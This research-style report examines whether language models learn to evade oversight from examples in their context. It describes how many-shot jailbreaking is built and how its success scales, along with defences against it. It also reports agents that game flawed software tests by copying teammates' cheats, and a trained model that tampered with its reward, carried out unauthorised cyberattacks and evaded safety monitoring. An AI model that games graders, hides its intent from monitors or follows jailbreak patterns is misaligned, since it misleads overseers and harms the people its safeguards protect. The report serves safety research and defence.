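# Whether language models can learn to circumvent oversight from examples in their context

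## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Chat assistants run on language models. So do agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a file system or a web browser, so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. A model's weights and context determine how it behaves. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed once the model is in use. The context is the text in the model's input at a given moment, which can include a developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, documents, and the output of tools.

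In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its current input, while its weights stay fixed. Developers routinely use it to adapt a model to a job by showing it a few samples of the work. The safety question is whether a model that reads examples of successful evasion or cheating picks up strategies that carry over to new tasks and new overseers. Inputs can now hold many such examples. GPT-3, released in 2020, could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, whereas Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million, according to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025). In many-shot jailbreaking, a user exploits this capacity by filling the input with sample dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

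### Learning from context and learning by training

*Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term "in-context learning" to Brown and colleagues, who defined it in 2020 as the ability to use knowledge from a model's first, general training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. For example, if the input contains three film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label, the model will usually supply the missing one, although nobody has stated the task. Each worked example is called a shot. Once the user clears the input, the examples no longer affect the model.

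Training changes a model's weights, which affects every later conversation. Post-training follows the general training and teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on a smaller set of texts. Let P(y | c, x; w) be the probability that a model with weights w gives the reply y to the request x after the context c. In-context learning is the change in P when c changes and w stays the same.

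Learning from context and learning through training are more alike than this suggests. The standard model architecture repeats a block of calculations many times. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that running such a block with some context gives the same result as running it without that context but with slightly altered weights. A passage of text can therefore act like a small, temporary training update, even though the model's stored weights don't change.

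How far learning from context generalises depends on the task and the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name always came before the description, then asked for the name given the description. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with all the facts in its context scored almost perfectly. The advantage was smaller on other tests, and it nearly vanished on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the material gave only one fact. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on learning artificial grammars. Fine-tuning did better on the grammar taught, and in-context results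 varied widely between models. Neither study concerns misconduct, but together they make it unsafe to assume that learning from context is mere repetition, or that it matches what training would have produced.

It is also unclear whether "learning" is the right word. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated two effects of worked examples: task recognition, where the examples only point the model to a task it already knows from training, and task learning, where the model picks up a new rule. Task learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition did not. A model trained on most of the public internet has very likely seen descriptions of cheating on software tests, so an example of a cheat may remind it of a known method more than teach it a new one. The result can be equally bad for whoever supervises the model, but only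 task learning would mean that examples can give a model an evasion it could not have produced before.

### The checks a model can meet

Oversight here means any check on a model's conduct. Refusal training is the part of post-training that makes a model turn down harmful requests. Unlike the other checks described here, this one is inside the model's own weights. A grader is an automated check, such as a set of software tests, that accepts or rejects finished work. A classifier is a separate program that labels a model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not. A monitor checks an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misconduct. In human review, a person reads some of what the model has done.

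These checks have to be circumvented in different ways. The context can defeat refusal training just by making the model less likely to refuse. Getting past a grader requires that the grader have a flaw and that the model find it, but the model often gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt passed. An agent watched by a monitor may get no feedback from it, and would have to make all of its actions look innocent, not only the result.

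Most of the experiments so far concern graders, and the misconduct they measure is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This report calls each instance a cheat. For example, suppose a model has to write a program that adds two numbers, and one of the tests mistakenly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test. A cheating program returns 5 in that case and adds correctly everywhere else. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems with this kind of defect. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the test inputs and allowed the model to stop and explain why it could not complete the task. Because every correct solution fails the faulty test, passing it is strong evidence of a cheat.

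Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, expresses the general idea with two quantities: J, the average quality of a system's work, and Ĵ, the average score the grader gives it. The telltale sign of a hack is that Ĵ rises while J falls, although J can also stay the same. In one working system that Wahi describes, revising a model's standing instructions raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

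### What an example of evasion can supply

Suppose a model reads a teammate's cheat, sees that it passed, and then cheats too. The example may have given the model a method, a piece of working code or a form of words to reuse. It may have been evidence that people or systems in that setting accept cheating, or it may have shown which attempts escaped detection and which did not.

Vaid's experiments tested separately the effects of showing agents how to cheat and of signalling that cheating is tolerated. When lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, without being told how it had fared, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Other agents cheated without a demonstration. They saw only a sentence stating that work which passes the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 (44%) worked out a cheat themselves and used it, compared with 4 of 68 in a group given neither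 the sentence nor an example.

Results from outside the study of cheating suggest the same thing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put reckless financial or sporting advice in a model's context and then asked it about unrelated matters. They presented identically worded advice either as an assistant's earlier answers, in a pattern left open for the model to continue, or as documents to consult. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers than when it appeared as documents, which produced almost none. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no such gap. The susceptible models were therefore affected far more by bad conduct presented as an assistant's established behavior than by bad conduct they only read about.

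Information about detection is harder to isolate, but it bears most directly on circumventing oversight. A model that has learned only a method or a sense of permission from its examples will cheat more often without being any better at escaping notice. Examples are usually labelled "accepted", which implies both that the conduct is allowed and that the check failed to catch it. Vaid added a line to some records stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. This does not separate the two effects, because the line both withdrew approval and reported detection. A cleaner test would include an explicit statement that a trick is forbidden and vary only whether the overseer had noticed it.

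### Four degrees of generalisation

If examples do change what a model does, the next matter is how far the change reaches. Transfer is the use of something learned from examples on a task or overseer that the examples did not cover, and claims about it come in four degrees:

- The same trick on the same task. The model reads a cheat for a problem and reuses it on that problem.
- The same trick on a new task. It special-cases the faulty test in a problem for which it has seen no cheat.
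- A new trick. Having read about special-cased tests, it finds some other flaw in the grading.
- Success against an overseer absent from the examples. Having read how others fooled a set of software tests, it gets misconduct past a monitor or a human reviewer.

The last two are independent of each other. A model can use an old trick on a new overseer that shares the old one's blind spot, or try a new trick on the old overseer. Whether a trick is new is also a matter of judgement. In Vaid's opening experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, yet they all used the same kind of cheat. It is better to classify cheats by the part of the process they exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks this way. Its classes range from padding an answer because the grader favours length, through shortcuts presented as reasoning and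 exploitation of a judge's blind spots, to tampering with the tests or logs. A move from one of these classes to another would be a new trick by any definition.

Becoming generally misaligned is different from learning to circumvent oversight. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, bad financial advice led to misaligned answers on 28.6% of a set of questions from which the researchers had removed anything close to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. The misaligned attitude generalised widely, but the result does not show that the model had learned a way to get past any safeguard.

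### Controls that a convincing experiment needs

The most basic control is neutral text of equal length, because long inputs disturb models whatever they contain. Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful requests with random tokens and found that at 200,000 tokens GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's had fallen from about 80%. If an experimenter had padded Grok's requests with examples of evasion instead, they could easily have attributed the drop to the examples. Liu and colleagues matched each harmful item with a safe one on the same subject, within two words of its length, and told the model to continue in the same manner. The model gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after the harmful text and never after the safe text, which rules out both length and the instruction alone as the cause.

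The next comparison is with examples that have no success labels, because the part of an example that seems to teach the lesson may have no effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in worked examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The layout, the kind of text and the set of possible answers mattered more. Their labels were answers to questions, not judgments of conduct, but the same caution applies here. If a model cheats as readily after examples of cheating without success labels as after examples labelled successful, it has not learned from the success.

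In a fresh session with an empty input, a model with fixed weights must return to its starting behaviour, because nothing is left to carry the change. A fresh session can measure how much of the change carries over in the text the experimenter supplies. Vaid gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work attached. When the conversation continued, with the earlier cheat still in context, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

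Testing a model on a held-out task, one for which the examples contain no solution, distinguishes reusing a strategy from copying an answer. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showing each agent cheating code from other tasks or earlier interactions. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known cheating mechanism, passed the ordinary grader and failed a stricter one that those mechanisms could not fool. Some weak models almost never copied a cheat, and neither did GPT-5.5, a strong one. Low copying can come from a lack of skill as well as from good conduct, so an experimenter who finds none should check whether the model can perform the cheat when asked to.

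Experiments seldom include the remaining control, a held-out overseer. It should differ from the overseer in the examples in what it can see, since otherwise both may share the same flaw. In Vaid, for example, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though cheats of the same kind passed the automatic tests. The agents had no particular reason to disguise their code from a reader, so this figure does not show how often a model that was trying to would succeed. Control evaluations measure that by testing whether safeguards would hold if the model were trying to defeat them.

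### Evasion that comes from training

Models are already known to acquire evasive habits through changes to their weights, but whether they can do so from context is a separate question. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model, Hacker-Opus, trained on 80 environments known to be open to cheating. In later simulations it tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. Wang and colleagues collect further cases, including models that kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent once training included a monitor of that reasoning. This transfer and concealment are serious, but they took many rounds of reward to instil, and they stay with the model in every session. *COBALT* (2026) makes the same distinction for programming tasks, separating hacking that a model learns in training from in-context hacking, which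 needs no change to its parameters.

The distinction is clear for a single model in a single session. It becomes less clear when text outlives the session, as when an agent keeps notes or a developer saves revised instructions. Wahi points out that a system can adapt without any change to its weights, because the adaptation accumulates in the stored text. People can inspect this text and delete bad entries, but its effect is harder to judge by reading, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot and a long one hardly at all.

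## Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker puts a real harmful request at the end of a long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with such requests, hoping that the model will do the same. Anthropic made the technique public on 2 April 2024 in a post titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, after briefing other companies in confidence. The paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reports the experiments. Its main result is a curve that relates the number of examples to the chance of a harmful answer.

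### The 2024 experiments

A model without refusal training wrote the example dialogues. Anil and colleagues joined up to 256 of them into one long conversation and sent it to the target model as a single input. This requires API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert an invented conversation history.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested the attack with three kinds of final request. Some asked for harmful help, such as with a disinformation campaign. Others were yes-or-no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy. The rest were innocent questions, placed after examples in which the assistant answered similar questions with insults. Claude 2.0, the 2023 Anthropic model that was also the main target of the attacks, classified whether each reply to a harmful request was a refusal. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

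Anil and colleagues summarise the outcome for Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures are less uniform. Insults appeared in half of the replies after only about 8 examples and in more than 90% after 256. Requests for harmful help were harder to unlock, as these shares of harmful replies show:

| Examples in the input | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
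|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The effect extended beyond Claude to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which all gave psychopathic answers to nearly every personality question once the input held more than about 128 examples. Part of the team also repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best automated attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

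### The power law

A success rate is uninformative while it stays near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which they could do even when the model would almost never have produced it. On every task they tried, the average followed a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples and P is the probability of the harmful answer. The left-hand side, the negative log-probability, is large when the answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the height of the curve, so a model with a large C starts out very unlikely to give the harmful answer. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as examples are added, and K is the level it approaches as n grows.

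Suppose that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, values invented to keep the arithmetic easy. With 4 examples, the right-hand side is 10/√4 = 5, so the probability is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. With 16 examples the right-hand side is 2.5, which gives about 8%; with 64 it is 1.25, or about 29%; and with 256 it is 0.625, or about 54%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability. These percentages are geometric means, because the formula averages logarithms, and some requests will lie well above or below them.

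The formula for converting the measured values into probabilities makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but it can also mislead when the answer is long. The exact wording of a long answer is always improbable, so the measured values for harmful instructions ran into the hundreds. Converting them would give meaninglessly small probabilities, so only the trend is informative for such answers.

When K is zero, taking logarithms again gives log(−log P) = log C − α·log n, a straight line in log n with intercept log C and slope −α. A defence can raise the intercept, so the attacker needs more examples, or bring the exponent α closer to zero, so extra examples help less.

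Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, including logic, trivia and common sense. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful behavior. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. If jailbreaking and in-context learning share a mechanism, making a model better at learning from examples also makes it easier to attack in this way.

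Whether enough examples will always work depends on K. If K is above zero, the typical probability can never exceed e^(−K), however long the input; with K = 3, the limit is about 5%. An early result in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) pointed to such a limit. Harmful examples broke the refusals of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but not those of Llama models. The examples made harmful answers from Llama more likely, but the probability levelled off, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged these models safe even with a very high number of examples. Anil and colleagues saw no levelling-off in Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers in inputs of nearly 70,000 tokens. They also broke Llama 2 70B, but on personality questions, where the bad answer is a single word. The two findings on Llama are compatible because writing out dangerous instructions is a much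 larger departure from a model's training.

### Whether the effect crosses topics

Anil and colleagues usually drew the examples and the final request from the same pool of topics. To find out whether the effect transfers between topics, they kept the final requests in the category of deception and changed the subject of the examples. Examples only about discrimination did not work, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception.

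This is real transfer, since none of the examples showed an answer to that kind of request. Varied examples may suggest an assistant that answers anything, while narrow ones suggest an assistant with one particular vice. But the varied set may instead have worked because one of its categories resembles deception more closely than discrimination does. Testing each remaining category alone would show whether this is the case.

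The full recovery was also specific to deception. Anil and colleagues tested four kinds of harmful request, each time leaving the target's category out of the examples. The attack was somewhat weaker in most cases, but it still grew stronger as they added examples. The model therefore learns something general from the examples as well as something specific to their subject.

This is the second of the four degrees of generalisation set out earlier, the same conduct on a new task. The overseer did not change, because the same refusal training applied to both the examples and the final request. The attacker found the way round the refusals, and the model only continued a pattern using knowledge it already had, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition than to learning a new skill. The examples would not help the answer get past a separate classifier that checks only the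 model's output, since the harmful text would be the same with or without them.

Anil and colleagues did consider that the model itself might do the circumventing. They warned, without testing the idea, that an agent that sees in its context what its environment rewards might learn to hack those rewards in ways that override its safety training.

### What post-training changed

Developers mainly train models to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which uses sample conversations that contain good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the better of the model's own answers. Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during each kind of training. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start of the curve, but the exponent did not fall.

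The researchers then trained models directly against the attack. They fine-tuned one on inputs that contained up to ten examples of bad conduct and ended in a harmless answer, and tested it with up to 30 examples. They also used reinforcement learning on similar inputs with a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged.

With the invented numbers above, doubling C from 10 to 20 lowers the typical probability at 256 examples from 54% to 29%, but the attacker can get back to 54% with 1,024 examples. Leaving C at 10 and halving α to 0.25 lowers the probability at 256 examples to about 8%, and getting back to 54% would take more than 65,000 examples. A higher intercept can protect a model whose context window is short enough, but it only postpones the problem if developers keep lengthening the window.

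The likely reason is that post-training changes a model's initial willingness to give a harmful answer, but not how readily it picks up patterns from its input. Models gain that ability mostly in pretraining, and developers want to keep it because users rely on it. On a Bayesian account, post-training lowers the prior probability of harmful behavior without changing how much each new example counts as evidence. Anil and colleagues also showed that a power law arises in a simplified model that averages a signal over all the examples, so that random variation shrinks as the number of examples grows. They did not check whether real models work this way.

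Another measurement fits this explanation. After fine-tuning, harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely, because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, so the training had changed the model's default behaviour without teaching it to disregard evidence of bad conduct.

### Later training against the attack

Training can change the exponent, though it doesn't always. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) flattened the curve in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it on about 4,000 conversations. These included ordinary chats and many-shot attacks in which the assistant's last reply was a refusal or a polite answer.

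They combined this with input sanitisation. A chat model's input contains special markers that show who is speaking, and a company hosting a model can strip these markers from what a user submits. An attacker then has to label the invented speakers in some other way. Half of the attacks in the training set used the genuine markers and half used substitutes.

When its input contained 48 examples of insulting replies, the original model answered politely only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges rated the answers. After fine-tuning, it answered politely 97% to 100% of the time. The share of appropriate answers to one set of harmful questions rose from about 55% to 98%. The slope disappeared or slightly reversed on three of the four test sets and only became shallower on the fourth. For that fourth set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work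 again at about 256 examples, which would need four times as much text as the model can take in.

The fine-tuned model still learned from harmless examples. It did as well as it had before fine-tuning on a test that required it to infer, from examples alone, how to label strings of ones and zeros. A developer can therefore make a model less responsive to examples of misconduct without making it worse at learning from examples in general, at least as measured by this task.

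Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the substitute markers in their training set. They report that without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training data. But they tested only one small model, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. They also suspect that the model resisted some of the sanitised attacks only because it could not interpret the unfamiliar markers, and a more capable model would probably have less trouble with them.

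### Changing or screening the input

A developer can also act on the input before the model reads it. Anthropic reported more success with classifying and modifying prompts than with fine-tuning. In one case, the attack's success rate dropped from 61% to 2% when text added before and after the user's input warned the model of a possible attempt to trick it. This result does not measure how well a classifier recognises the attack. Screening is also limited because it depends on recognising a pattern, and Anil and colleagues found that changing the layout of the dialogues moved the intercept but left the slope nearly the same.

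Anil and colleagues also tried placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack. This barely helped, lowering the attack's success rate from 61% to 54% when the attack contained 205 harmful examples. They considered it impractical to keep adding refusals as attacks grew longer.

A single example of a refusal may protect a model better if it comes at the end of the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appended one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on two small open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

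Chen and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while adding harmful examples before a request the models would normally refuse. With one example, the activity resembled what harmful requests usually produce. It moved steadily away from that pattern with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay among the patterns for harmless requests. So the models seem to have gradually stopped treating the request as one to refuse.

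Their explanation is that each example acts like a small step of harmful fine-tuning, and the final refusal like a step in the opposite direction. This applies an equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved for blocks of a model. The drift is consistent with this explanation, but the argument depends on every step being small enough for a simple approximation to hold, and it does not show that one refusal must cancel any number of harmful examples. These models process text from left to right, so a refusal added after a request can influence the answer that follows but cannot change how the model has already processed the request.

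### Length or content

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the input matters more than what the examples contain, whereas the explanations above all assume that the model responds to the content. They tested Llama and Qwen models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 clearly harmful requests. The success rate varied mostly with the length of the text rather than the number of examples in it. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on Llama models often better. Even meaningless filler text could work. In contrast to the 2024 result, they found no consistent advantage in using examples on varied topics.

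If this held generally, it would undermine the idea that models learn misconduct from examples, but Kim and colleagues' main experiments also included an instruction telling the model to misbehave. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted until the input approached its maximum length. The main experiments therefore show how well a model withstands a hostile instruction surrounded by a lot of text. Examples of bad conduct may add little there because the instruction already asks for it.

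The effect of input length alone varies. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, random padding made one model refuse more often and another less often. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b stayed comparatively safe with 64,000-token inputs when the harmful request was stated outright.

Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before post-training and found that only harmful examples made it more likely to comply. The post-trained version resisted harmful examples better but harmless ones worse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. That training may have made the model more resistant to long runs of harmful dialogue in particular, without making its refusals reliable in long inputs generally.

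### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) more directly separated the effect of the examples' content from the effect of their number. The assistant complied in every example, but some requests were harmful and others were ordinary. If models learn only that "the assistant complies", both kinds of example should weaken refusals equally. Dai and Patel placed between 4 and 128 examples before each of 1,404 harmful requests, cut every example to at most 2,000 characters, and varied the share of harmful examples from none to all.

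With the total number of examples held constant, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed hardly any change in compliance. Prompt length alone is a poor explanation for the increases, since the length of the examples was also capped.

To isolate the effect of the harmless examples, Dai and Patel fitted this equation:

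log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·log(H + 1) + β₂·log(B + 1)

P is now the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, H is the number of harmful examples, and B is the number of benign ones. A negative β₂ means benign examples make compliance less likely. β₂ was −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma, so adding 63 benign examples would cut the odds of compliance by roughly half in both. For OLMo it was indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-OSS-20B it was +0.03, which would raise the odds by about 14%.

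Ordinary helpful exchanges reinforced good conduct in Llama and Gemma, even though they had nothing to do with safety. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples were as dangerous as harmful ones, since both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. A likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues' main experiments included a hostile instruction, whereas Dai and Patel describe inputs made up of earlier exchanges followed by the request.

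OLMo's developers release versions of the model from different stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when it began to respond differently to the two kinds of example. After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.09, and every kind of compliance encouraged more compliance. The effect vanished after the next stage, preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model towards the one that people or other models prefer. Post-training can therefore change what a model learns from examples in its context, as well as how likely it is to misbehave without them. This evidence comes from a single family of models.

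The most recent examples had the most influence. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, putting the harmless ones last rather than the harmful ones lowered compliance by about 13 percentage points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' single refusal at the end of the input helped, while Anil and colleagues' 20 refusals at the start had little effect.

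Examples in the context can influence a model's reply even when it refuses. When every sample answer began with the same stock word, Llama copied the word in 87% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied the examples' wording when it refused. A test that counts only refusals would miss this difference.

### Results on 2026 models

Vulnerability varies widely among newer open models. Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, responded strongly to harmful examples, while GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, barely responded even when given 128. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically to withstand long runs of harmful examples.

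The evidence for the leading closed models is less direct. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five AI judges agreed. One group of attacks used six fixed ways of disguising or framing a request, including a short series of examples. The group as a whole succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Franco did not test this group on the newer Fable 5.1.

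Each of the six methods accounts for a sixth of the attempts, so even if every success in the pooled figures had come from the short series of examples, that method's success rate would have been about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Attacks that adapt their wording to the model's replies succeeded much more often, on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1.

These low rates do not show how the same models would respond to hundreds of examples. Claude 2.0 also refused almost everything after four examples, but it gave harmful answers to 39% to 73% of requests after 205 examples. A test with a few examples mainly measures the intercept, which ordinary post-training was already raising in 2024. Measuring the exponent requires running the same requests with increasing numbers of examples.

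## Why examples can outweigh training

Ordinary post-training makes a model less likely to misbehave, but a few hundred invented dialogues in its context can undo much of that effect. A common explanation is that the model infers from its input what task it is doing or what kind of character is speaking. Training determines which character is most likely at the start. Each example then shifts the probabilities, and enough examples can outweigh any starting probability short of certainty.

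### Examples as evidence

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose that the assistant in a conversation either complies with harmful requests or refuses them. After n independent examples,

odds of "complies" = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The prior odds are the odds before any examples. Each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a complying assistant would produce that example divided by the probability that a refusing one would. A ratio of 3 means a complying assistant is three times as likely as a refusing one to produce the example, and a ratio of 1 means the example carries no information.

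The table shows the probability of "complies" when every example has a ratio of 3, for two invented starting points:

| Examples | Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 | Prior odds of 1 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.00008% |
| 8 | 39.6% | 0.007% |
| 9 | 66.3% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 98.2% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 30.1% |
| 17 | 99.99% | 56.4% |

Suppose each example triples the odds of bad behaviour. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, they pass even at the 9th example, because 3⁸ is 6,561 and 3⁹ is 19,683. If they start at 1 to 100 million, they pass even at the 17th. An attacker therefore needs only eight more examples to overcome training that makes bad behaviour 10,000 times less likely at the outset. Reducing the likelihood ratio, the factor by which each example multiplies the odds, protects the model better. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, an attacker would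 need 23 examples rather than 9 in the first case, and with a ratio of 1 no number would be enough.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that the hypotheses might be about what sort of character the model is playing. On this account, general training teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting what people will write requires some representation of those people. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. Everything the Assistant does is therefore evidence about what sort of character it is.

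The same action can be evidence of different traits in different circumstances. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can become hostile on unrelated subjects, but this does not happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

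### A formula for the learning curve

If models do update in this way, the chance of a behaviour should rise with the number of examples along a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived its formula. For two hypotheses, it amounts to

P(n) = w·p⁺ + (1 − w)·p⁻

w = ρ⁺(p⁺)^(En) / [ρ⁺(p⁺)^(En) + ρ⁻(p⁻)^(En)]

P(n) is the probability that the model continues the behaviour after n examples. One hypothesis favours the behaviour and gives it probability p⁺, while the other gives it probability p⁻. Their prior probabilities are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. E measures how much evidence each example carries, and w is the updated probability of the first hypothesis. The table above assumes (p⁺/p⁻)^E = 3. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the curve levels off at p⁺. The derivation treats all examples as identical, although real examples differ.

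Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came in equal parts from five random sources, so the models' priors should have been equal, and the priors they recovered from the models' behaviour were roughly so. The Bayesian formula fitted complete learning curves about as well as a power law and two other formulas did. When they fitted each formula to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest best, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the power law.

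They then imitated post-training by fine-tuning the models on just one of the five sources. The prior shifted abruptly to that source once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other four sources, so heavy training can both lower a behaviour's prior and damage the knowledge behind it. Preference optimisation worsened prediction even for the favoured source, and all the formulas fitted less well afterwards.

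The results on real models were less decisive. Arora and colleagues tested seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning problems, personality questions and harmful requests. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and a logistic curve with no theoretical basis had the lowest average error. They concluded that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating, but did not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian.

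They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not changed how readily examples bring it back. With enough examples, the updated probability of the harmful hypothesis still rose until it levelled off. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' results for Claude 2.0, but it rests on a single pair of models. Training can also weaken the effect of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery later trained the same small Llama model and, in Bayesian terms, reduced the likelihood ratio of each harmful example.

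### Sudden changes in behaviour

The table above probably exaggerates how quickly evidence builds up, because the tenth example of a kind tells a model less than the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper first posted in November 2025, allow for this with the equation

log odds = b + γ·n^(1−d)

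Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and d is a discount between 0 and 1. With no discount and γ equal to the logarithm of 3, the equation reproduces the table. With a discount of 0.5, the odds pass even at the 71st example instead of the 9th for one prior, and at the 282nd instead of the 17th for a lower one. A lower prior then gives more protection than the simple calculation suggests, though still a finite amount.

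Converting log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve. The probability hardly moves at first, changes quickly around the halfway point and then levels off.

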